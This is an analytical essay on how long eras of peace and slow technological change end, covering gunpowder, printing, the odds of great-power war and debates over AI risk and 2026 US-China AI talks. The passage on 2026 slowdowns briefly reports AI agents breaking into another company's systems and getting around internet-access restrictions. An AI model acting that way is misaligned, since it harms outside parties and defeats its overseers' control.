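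Industrial growth gave Germany the means to build a large navy and a huge army, but it did not make war in 1914 inevitable. British leaders faced a larger industrial rival in the United States and gave way to it peacefully in the Americas. The immediate causes of the war were rival alliances, the Ottoman retreat from the Balkans, Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbia, and decisions a few dozen men took in July. Railways made those decisions more dangerous because the German war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could mobilise.

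The table describes the American order in the same terms. Fighting between its members has been rare. The closest case was in 1974, when Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup backed by the military government of Greece, a fellow NATO member.

| Period | Area | Wars inside it | Technological change | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman peace, 27 BC–AD 180 (206 years) | Mediterranean and much of western Europe | A civil war and several large revolts | Slow | Frontier wars, a failed succession and disease |
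| East Asia, 1368–1841 (473 years) | China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan | Two between the main states by Kang's count, many on the northern frontier | Slow | British steamships and guns, then rebellion |
| Tokugawa Japan, 1638–1853 (215 years) | Japan | Almost none | Slow, especially in weapons | American steamships, then rivals with imported rifles |
| Europe, 1815–1914 (99 years) | Europe and the main sea routes | Four between great powers | Fast | Rival alliances and Balkan crises, after industry had spread |
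| American order, 1945–2026 (81 years so far) | North America, western Europe, parts of Asia and the Pacific | Very few between allies, many on its edges | Fast, then slower in rich countries after about 1970 | Has not clearly ended |

The longest periods of order all had slow technological change, but this is weak evidence that slow change kept the peace. Before 1800, technology changed slowly nearly everywhere, including in places at war.

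### Gunpowder

Gunpowder is the classic example of a technology that upset political orders. The historian Michael Roberts introduced the idea of a "military revolution" in a 1955 lecture, and Geoffrey Parker developed it in *The Military Revolution* (1988). In Parker's account, siege cannon could knock down high medieval walls, so Italian engineers built low, thick walls with projecting bastions, from which defenders could fire along every face of the fortress. Capturing such a fortress took months and a much larger army. Several European armies therefore grew about tenfold between 1530 and 1710, and only governments that could tax and borrow on a large scale could pay for them.

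In 1454 and 1455 Italy's main states made peace and formed a league, which prevented any general war among them for forty years. Charles VIII of France ended this peace by invading in 1494. He could do so mainly because France was bigger than any Italian state and had a claim to the throne of Naples. The ruler of Milan had also encouraged him to come. Charles's mobile bronze cannon took some fortresses in hours, but the Italians had cannon too.

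The fall of Constantinople in 1453 is similar. Ottoman guns breached walls that had stood for a thousand years, but the city had perhaps 7,000 defenders against an army around ten times that size. The Byzantine Empire had already lost nearly all its land.

Gunpowder also helped to create orders. The Ming used firearms in the wars that brought them to power in 1368. Japanese smiths copied Portuguese guns in the 1540s, and the warlords who unified Japan used them in large numbers. A weapon that favours large, well-organised armies can break up an old order and then help the winner to impose a new one.

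The economic historian Philip Hoffman thinks technology alone explains too little, since the Chinese had invented gunpowder and fell behind in using it. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he models war as a tournament. Two rulers can compete for a prize worth P. Each pays a fixed cost b to take part and then buys military strength at a unit cost of c₁ or c₂. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of their combined strength. If both fight, that combined strength is

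Z = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

and it is worth the second ruler's while to take part only if

P × (c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂))² ≥ b

Hoffman argues that European rulers kept improving their weapons because they were evenly matched and fought constantly. By his estimate, the rate of effective fire per French infantryman rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750. Suppose two rulers can fight over a prize worth 100, and taking part costs each of them 10. If both have a unit cost of 1, each expects to gain 25 before paying the 10, so they fight. If the second ruler's unit cost is 4, he expects to gain only 4 and stays at home, so there is no war and nobody learns how to make better guns. China was too strong for most of its neighbours to challenge, and the Tokugawa had no domestic rivals left.

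Hoffman's model connects the two halves of Cowen's stasis, at least for weapons. A dominant power discourages war, and the resulting peace slows military innovation until outsiders from a more competitive region arrive with better ships. The model fits the Ming, the Qing and the Tokugawa well, but it fits the American order less well because the United States kept spending heavily on new weapons in peacetime, both during its rivalry with the Soviet Union and after that rivalry ended.

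### Printing

Cowen's main example is printing. On Marginal Revolution, he calls it a "moot point" whether the press deserves blame for the upheavals that followed, and adds that it worked in combination with other innovations. The dates also leave room for many other causes. Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450 and had printed Bibles for sale by 1455. Luther published his theses in 1517, about 67 years after the press, and the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, about 168 years after it.

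In the intervening decades, printing grew quickly without causing much trouble. Sixty of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, most of them religious and in Latin. The Catholic Church was one of their best customers. It ordered indulgences, the certificates of reduced punishment for sin that Luther later attacked. Mowshowitz calls the transition gradual and doubts that most Europeans would have noticed much change before the Reformation.

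Books also became cheaper over generations. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) found that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 percent faster in the next century than otherwise similar cities, probably because cheap textbooks taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping. But economists have found no effect of printing on income or productivity across whole economies, which are the measures that would define radical change today.

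*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) provides the best evidence that printing helped the Reformation. Cities with many readers might have attracted both printers and Protestant preachers, so Rubin used distance from Mainz to predict which cities would get a press. Printers spread outward from Mainz in rough circles, and being near it should not by itself have made a city Protestant. By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. The published version (Rubin 2014) gives at least 29 points for 1600.

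The effect is large, although distance from Mainz is an imperfect tool. Many cities near Mainz belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, where weak central authority let local rulers choose their religion. Rubin adjusts for differences between cities, but his adjustments may not remove all of this bias. He also says the Reformation had other causes, such as the Ottoman threat, which led the emperor to make concessions to the reformers. *The reformation and the book* doubts that the German pattern held elsewhere in Europe.

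Competition among printers also affected whether printing spread radical ideas. In *Media, markets and institutional change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) found that printers produced more Protestant works in cities where more firms were competing in 1517. A city's only printer had the same technology but less reason to risk printing Luther's work. In a later summary for LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Seabold estimate that one extra printing firm cut local book prices by 25 percent.

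The link between the Reformation and the religious wars is also indirect. The followers of Jan Hus, a Czech reformer whom the Church burned in 1415, fought off several crusades in Bohemia before Gutenberg had printed anything. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 then prevented a major religious war in Germany for 63 years, although printing presses were common there. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France eventually sided with Protestant Sweden because both feared the Habsburg dynasty.

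In East Asia, by contrast, Chinese printers were making books from carved woodblocks by the ninth century, yet Kang (2014), in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, finds that religious violence on the European scale was rare. Woodblocks differed from European printing in that they suited large print runs of standard texts better than quick pamphlets. And a printed Christian tract inspired the leader of the Taiping Rebellion, which broke out after the long peace Kang describes. Printing seems to help religious conflict spread where people already have something to fight about.

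### Rising powers and the spread of technology

Britain's loss of industrial leadership fits power transition theory, a more general account of how orders end that A. F. K. Organski proposed in *World Politics* (1958). He saw international politics as a hierarchy in which a dominant state and its friends benefit from the existing rules. Countries industrialise at different times, so a large latecomer can catch up within a few decades. War is most likely when a challenger is roughly equal to the leader and dissatisfied with the rules.

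Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980), using the strongest states from 1860 to 1975. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one contender was overtaking another, and in none of the other ten. The result rests on only five wars. Because half the overtakings happened without war, the theory depends heavily on what makes a challenger dissatisfied, which is much harder to measure than steel production.

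Power transition theory, in which a dissatisfied rising state challenges the dominant one, explains only one of the older endings. Germany was such a challenger in 1914. Rome had no rising equal in 180, since Parthia had just lost a war to it. Britain had never belonged to the Chinese hierarchy, so it did not need to overtake China within it. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and Kang argue that the theory is a generalisation from European history and that East Asian dynasties usually fell for internal reasons.

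In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy did more to help one country overtake another than being the first to dominate new industries. Many scholars had focused on those industries, such as cotton in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a new industry makes up 3 percent of an economy and doubles its productivity, total output rises by about 3 percent. If a general-purpose technology raises productivity by 10 percent in industries that make up 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 6 percent. The second gain depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and mechanics than on a few brilliant scientists.

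Ding examines three cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain was better than its rivals at using iron machinery in many trades because it had many skilled mechanics. In the second, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and had better scientific laboratories, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. In the late twentieth century, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, because Japanese firms outside electronics were slower to adopt computers.

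Ding's argument is more convincing about economic leadership than about the end of an order. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book does not try to explain all of Britain's rise, only how technology contributed if it was the driving force. His three cases also leave plenty of room for other explanations, such as the size of the American market or Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s. The United States spread industrial technology most successfully, but Britain went to war with Germany in 1914.

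A country can also gain a decisive military advantage from a few machines, even if most of its economy does not yet use the same technology. A single steamship, the *Nemesis*, helped give Britain such an advantage over the Qing. Britain needed engineers, ironworks and coal for this, but only a small part of what they produced had to reach the Chinese coast.

### Lags and small numbers

Long delays separated most of these inventions from the upheavals that people connect with them.

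| Technology | Starting date | Upheaval | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Europe | 1326, first known picture | Fall of Constantinople, 1453 | 127 years |
| Printing press | About 1450 | Luther's theses, 1517 | 67 years |
| Printing press | About 1450 | Thirty Years' War, 1618 | 168 years |
| Steam engine | 1712, first practical engine | British steamers near Canton, 1841 | 129 years |
| Cheap steel | 1856, Bessemer's process | First World War, 1914 | 58 years |

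The delays are rough figures because they depend on which events are chosen. Counting from James Watt's steam engine patent of 1769 cuts the steam delay to 72 years, while counting from the first Chinese recipes for gunpowder makes the gunpowder delay centuries longer. The choice of upheaval matters just as much, as the two rows for printing show. Delays can also be short. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb less than seven years later.

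The delay was also much shorter for countries that met a finished technology from outside. Europeans and Americans had spent more than a century developing steam power, but the Tokugawa shogunate fell 15 years after Perry's steamships arrived. The time an order has left may therefore depend less on when a technology was invented than on whether its own members or outsiders are developing it.

Four cases can disprove a general claim, but they are too few to establish how often something happens. The Roman peace ended without a new technology, so technology isn't the only thing that ends such periods. Nor does it always end them quickly, since the European order survived nearly a century of radical technological change. If Japan is counted as part of the East Asian order, there are three older orders, and technology was arguably the main cause of the end of one. Even if those three were a random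 sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such orders ended mainly by technology would run from about 1 to 91 percent.

These periods are a biased sample because historians remember the ones that lasted. The forty-year Italian peace rarely appears on such lists, and many shorter periods have no name. The cases also differ in kind. Rome was an empire, the Chinese order was a hierarchy of separate states, and the Concert was an agreement among rough equals, but none was an alliance system with elected governments.

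Historians also choose the end dates of these periods partly in hindsight, and they may later date the end of the American order to a year that has already passed. Few Romans in 181 could have known that their peace was over, and European diplomats kept holding conferences for decades after the Crimean War.

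## Whether an unusual calm should be expected to end

The older periods of order lasted between 99 and 473 years, a range too wide to predict when the American order will end. Rarity alone is also a poor guide to how soon something will end, yet Cowen's prediction seems to assume that a condition this unusual can't last much longer.

### Rare and brief

A condition can be rare because it ends quickly or because it seldom begins. Suppose that in any turbulent year there is a probability a that calm begins, and in any calm year a probability b that it ends. Over a very long history, the share of calm years is

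a ÷ (a + b)

If turbulent periods last 490 years on average and calm periods last 10, then 2 percent of all years are calm. The share is the same if the averages are 4,900 and 100 years. Someone living in a calm period should expect another 10 years of it in the first case and another 100 in the second, although calm is equally rare in both.

Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since 1977. The years since then are a tiny fraction of the time people lived with the disease, but nobody thinks smallpox is due back, because the reason for its absence is well known. People who worry about its return mostly worry about a release from a laboratory, which was the source of the last known cases, in Birmingham in 1978.

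Cowen's intuition is more plausible if the calm since 1945 was luck in an unchanged world, as Clauset's analysis allows. The coming decades would then probably be bloodier than the last eight. But a great-power war would not be overdue, because the risk of one starting in 2027 would be the same as it was in 1950.

### How the risk changes with age

The hazard rate is the probability that something that has lasted until now will end in the next year. For a radioactive atom it is constant, so an old atom is as likely to decay as a new one. For an adult human it rises, roughly doubling every eight years. For some other things, such as books in print, it falls (the Lindy pattern), so a book that has sold for a century will probably outlast one published last spring.

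The table shows the chance of a great-power war under each pattern, assuming that the yearly risk is now 1.2 percent, after 81 years of peace.

| Yearly risk as the peace gets older | Next 30 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each time its age doubles (Lindy) | 27% | 55% |
| Stays constant | 31% | 71% |
| Doubles each time its age doubles | 36% | 86% |

Over 30 years, the pattern makes only a modest difference. The present level of risk matters much more, and that level cannot be inferred from how rare the peace is.

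The absence of war can't show which pattern of risk is right either. The chance of 81 years without war is about 44 percent if the risk is a constant 1 percent a year, and also if it is 2 percent a year for the first half of the period and zero after that.

The irregular timing of interstate wars since 1823 suggests that the risk of war stays constant, at least for wars in general. Okamoto and colleagues found long gaps between conflicts involving the same two states, which suggests that the risk falls as peace lasts, although combining pairs that fight often with pairs that rarely fight would also produce some long gaps. Risk could also fall because governments learn from crises. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from provoking each other at sea.

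An estimate of the risk of great-power war can fall even if the risk itself does not. Suppose that someone in 1945 thought two futures equally likely. In one, great powers would keep fighting at the average rate since 1815, about once every 22 years. In the other, they would fight a tenth as often. After 81 quiet years, this person should give the first future a probability of only about 3 percent.

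A rising risk of war would mean that whatever supports the peace is weakening. The end of New START, doubts about American guarantees, and the recent increase in smaller interstate conflicts all suggest that it is. Memory of war may be another support. Of the 16 million Americans who served in the Second World War, fewer than 1 percent were still alive in 2025. But customs can outlast the memory of what they replaced. Duelling, for example, has not returned even though hardly anyone alive has seen a duel.

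The risk of war between nuclear powers probably fell after the early 1960s, as the superpowers learned to manage their rivalry, and has probably risen since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. More frequent crises between these powers, or crises that came closer to war, would be stronger evidence that the risk had risen than another year without war would be that it had fallen.

### Forecasts from 81 quiet years

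The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. It starts from complete ignorance, treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and then adjusts for the record. After n years without a great-power war, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

With n = 81, this gives 1 ÷ 83, or 1.2 percent, for the next year and 30 ÷ 112, or 27 percent, for the next 30 years.

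The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same formula by another route. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and assumed that he had come at a random point in its existence. On that assumption, there was a 50 percent chance that he was in the middle half of its life, so it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. For something that has already lasted t years, his argument, which he published in 1993, puts the chance that it ends within the next Y years at

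Y ÷ (t + Y)

By the same calculation, the long peace also has a 27 percent chance (30 ÷ 111) of ending within 30 years, and a 50 percent chance of lasting between 27 and 243 more years. If the peace began only in 1953, after the Korean War, the chance of it ending within 30 years rises to 29 percent.

The agreement between Laplace's rule and Gott's method adds little support to either estimate, because the two methods are nearly the same. If Laplace's rule counts days instead of years, its answer becomes almost identical to Gott's. Laplace's rule also assumes, before any evidence, an average risk of 50 percent a year, which is implausibly high here. A common alternative starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities and roughly halves the answer.

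Forecasts from past rates of great-power war vary far more.

| Basis of the forecast | Next year | Next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, 81 quiet years | 0.6% | 14% |
| Laplace or Gott, 81 quiet years | 1.2% | 27% |
| The two world wars, at their average rate since 1815 | 0.9% | 25% |
| Six great-power wars, at their average rate since 1815 | 2.8% | 57% |
| The same six wars, at their average rate from 1815 to 1945 | 4.5% | 75% |
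| Levy's 64 wars, at their average rate from 1495 to 1975 | 12% | 98% |

The last two rows are hard to believe, because they assume that nothing important has changed since 1945, or even since Henry VIII's time. Laplace's rule, by contrast, ignores everything before 1945. The observer with two possible futures uses both periods and gets about 15 percent for the next 30 years. A reasonable forecast is probably between that and 57 percent, which is alarming.

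These forecasts use only a number of years and sometimes a number of wars, so they include no information about AI. At the start of 1914, 43 years after the last war between great powers, Laplace's rule would have put the risk of another that year at 2.2 percent, regardless of the Austrian government's view of Serbia.

The physicist Carlton Caves made a similar objection to Gott's argument, which gives anything an even chance of reaching twice its present age. Caves offered to bet that each of six elderly dogs would die before doubling its age. Anyone who knows how long dogs live should use that knowledge. Gott also assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. That assumption fails here because Cowen asked about the end of the calm just when AI had given him a reason to expect it.

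If slow technological change began around 1970, Gott's formula gives only a 35 percent chance that it ends in the next 30 years. Cowen was certain it would end because he had looked at what AI could do, not because such periods are rare. That is a better reason than rarity, but it does not apply to the peace.

### The survivorship objection

All these forecasts treat quiet years as evidence of safety. But if deterrence had failed badly in 1962 or 1983, fewer people would be here to count them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper that dealt largely with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. If a catastrophe has probability P, and observers survive it with probability Q, the chance that surviving observers find one in their past is

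PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving it, only 9 percent of survivors would find the catastrophe in their past. Survivors who relied on their own history would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five.

For nuclear war, Q can stand for the share of the population left afterwards. In a hypothetical safe world, nuclear war could not have happened by 2026, while in a dangerous one it had a 50 percent chance and would have left a tenth as many people. A quiet history is twice as likely in the safe world, and by that measure it favours safety by two to one. Among people alive in 2026, everyone in the safe world would look back on a quiet history, as would 91 percent across all the ways the dangerous world could have gone. If these shares are the right comparison, a quiet history favours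 safety by only 1.1 to one and is almost worthless as evidence.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the shadow does not bias estimates of risk in the way survivorship bias would. One reason to doubt the bias is that, in the same example, the dangerous world contains on average only 55 percent as many people in 2026 as the safe one, so being alive at all is evidence against the dangerous world. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.91 gives 0.5, which restores the original ratio of two to one. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad illustrates the same point. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen has good reason to think they missed on purpose, even though he could not have noticed anything if they had killed him.

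The correction depends on treating one's own existence as evidence for theories that predict more people. Philosophers disagree about whether this is valid, because the same reasoning seems to favour any theory in which the universe contains an enormous number of people. The prisoner does not need this reasoning, since he existed before the shots and can treat his survival as ordinary evidence. Cowen was in a similar position as a baby during the Cuban missile crisis. The problem is harder for people born after 1983, because they did not exist before the dangers in question.

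The anthropic shadow also matters much less for wars without nuclear weapons. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, so a war on that scale would leave nearly everyone alive to record it. People also survive near misses, so these are useful evidence even to someone who fully accepts the objection.

### Whether the two stabilities are independent

Cowen's stasis consists of the American security order and slow technological change, and on the charitable reading it ends when either one does. If the long peace is used as a stand-in for the security order, Gott's formula gives a 27 percent chance that the order fails within 30 years and a 35 percent chance that slow technological change ends in the same period. If the two are independent, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one ends and a 9 percent chance that both do.

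Suppose instead that a great-power war would come only if technology sped up first. The chance that the stasis ends then falls to 35 percent, but the chance of losing both the security order and slow technological change triples to 27 percent. So if technology and order are closely linked, the stasis is less likely to end, but its end would be more dangerous.

Technological change can help end a security order, but it does not always do so. Steamships helped bring down the East Asian order, while the American order survived the rapid technological change of 1945 to 1970. War can also speed up technological change. The Second World War accelerated work on radar, penicillin and nuclear fission because governments funded it almost without limit. Fear of falling behind can have a similar effect in peacetime. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States founded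 NASA, which by 1966 was receiving more than 4 percent of the federal budget.

Disorder can also destroy research. The Nazis drove Jewish scientists out of German universities, and several of them later helped build the American atomic bomb. A war over Taiwan would give governments a strong reason to spend more on AI, but factories on the island make most of the world's advanced chips, and losing them would probably slow AI down for years.

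### From "ending anyway" to "take the plunge"

Cowen thinks nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, so he treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He calls this position radical agnosticism. On Marginal Revolution, he adds that people who argue about the subject for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together. He still supports work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

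Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten accused Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", which infers "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He asked readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that wouldn't be reassuring. Listing dozens of peaceful possibilities wouldn't make an attack unlikely, because the possibilities may not be equally likely.

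Alexander thinks precedents don't settle the matter either. About a hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, but he counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its ancestor. The first set of cases suggests that the risk of AI causing human extinction is near zero, and the second that it is near 100 percent. He estimated it at 33 percent.

Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. But his own rule for total ignorance, assigning a probability of 50 percent, is also flawed, because applying it to three mutually exclusive outcomes gives a total of 150 percent. He also doesn't address Cowen's claim that the stasis is ending anyway, which is the strongest support for Cowen's conclusion.

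That claim shows that holding back has risks, but to justify the plunge, Cowen would also need to show that those risks are at least as large as the risks of going ahead. By Gott's formula, the long peace has an 11 percent chance of ending within ten years. If AI were the only other threat to the calm, delaying AI for ten years would have an 89 percent chance of preserving the calm for that long. If the other causes are that slow, the claim that the calm is "ending anyway" is a weak argument for haste.

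Mowshowitz replied with an analogy to flying. He would not board an aeroplane that he was only 90 percent sure would land safely, and if someone told him that everybody would have to fly eventually, he would start working on aeroplane safety. He agrees with Cowen that permanent stasis is impossible, and in 2023 he had no hope of stopping the next generation of models. But the inevitability of change is a poor reason to accept it at the first opportunity.

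In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, accepts even more of Cowen's case. He agrees that AI will be transformative, that its benefits will probably outweigh its harms, and that the United States must stay ahead of China. "We're taking the plunge alright," he writes, but he thinks how to go ahead is still a choice. He compares AI with the Covid pandemic, when some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted no restrictions, but the better policy was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and wear masks in the meantime. For AI, he proposes a huge alignment research effort and independent testing, with laboratories promising not to release models that fail.

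Aschenbrenner also remembers the German health minister saying in early March 2020 that Covid was nothing to worry about, and two days later that it was inevitable. Both times, the conclusion was to do nothing. Cowen's argument has some of the same fatalism. Aschenbrenner notes that Cowen had been just as agnostic about forecasts of AI progress a year earlier, and that those forecasts turned out to be right.

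Aschenbrenner doubts that an agreement to halt AI would hold. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. AI improves so quickly that anyone who broke a halt could soon overtake everyone who observed it. This is a strong objection to a complete halt but a weaker one to a slower pace, because a country that slows down keeps its researchers and computers and can speed up again if a rival cheats.

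China is the hardest part of Cowen's argument to answer. Mowshowitz imagines, without endorsing the figures, a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if the United States builds the most powerful AI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China does. If those were the only options, the United States should race, but it might do much better with a third, in which both countries slow down and make the technology safer. Cowen dismissed that option because he saw no prospect of international cooperation.

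### Slowing down and cooperating in 2026

In 2026 some AI companies slowed themselves down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools.

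On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

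These pauses show that developers have more choices than full speed or a permanent stop. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a strong reason to keep its pauses brief.

Governments had begun to cooperate on AI well before 2026. In November 2023, less than eight months after Cowen's post, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. A year later, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

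Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the US and Chinese governments had just held their first AI dialogue under Trump, who was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that Trump and Xi's Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, but used "AI" where the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

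Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and help the countries share ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this did not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's own account mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, according to Centrum.cz. By late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

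Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when negotiations would start. On the same trip he told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the agreement on military AI would not affect competition between the two countries and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the week of the summit, Trump's government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while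 keeping its technological advantage.

Cowen was therefore wrong that no cooperation was available. The United States and China are cooperating on accidents and on human control of weapons. But his argument only needed to rule out an agreement to develop AI more slowly, and neither country has promised to do that. The existing cooperation could still make going ahead with AI safer, which is what Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner wanted. For example, a warning that reaches the other capital within an hour might keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack.

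In early December, with another Trump–Xi meeting due at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, the most ambitious plan came from Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt an AI safety "pact" in Manchester in November 2027, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on enikos.gr based on Politico's reporting. He would need support from both Washington and Beijing, and few people know what the pact would contain. Even if he succeeds, the pact will come more than four years after Cowen's post. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

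## How AI could end, prolong or leave intact the two stabilities

A technology can improve for decades before it changes an economy, as electric motors did. Whether slow technological change has already ended therefore depends on whether we measure the abilities of AI systems or their effects on society.

### What AI systems can do

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,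 and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

A tenfold increase in AI time horizon is harder to achieve at some points on this scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

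The tasks also tend to have answers that a computer can check. METR's update added some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

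ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI-specific supporting software and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's neutral software. Even the lower score is high, but the organisers warn that closed puzzles don't capture open-ended real-world problems.

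METR investigated Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most for judging how long the acceleration could last.

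The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because everyday work is messier than a test. Naam's figures are probably a better guide to what employers will soon get from AI.

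### What has changed in the economy

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25.0 percent in the survey ending on 1 November, after the bureau replaced "AI" in its question with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. Among firms with at least 250 employees, average use over six surveys reached 40.7 percent, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

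Firms have adopted AI faster than they expected. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that only 20 to 23 percent of firms surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 expected to be using AI six months later.

Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

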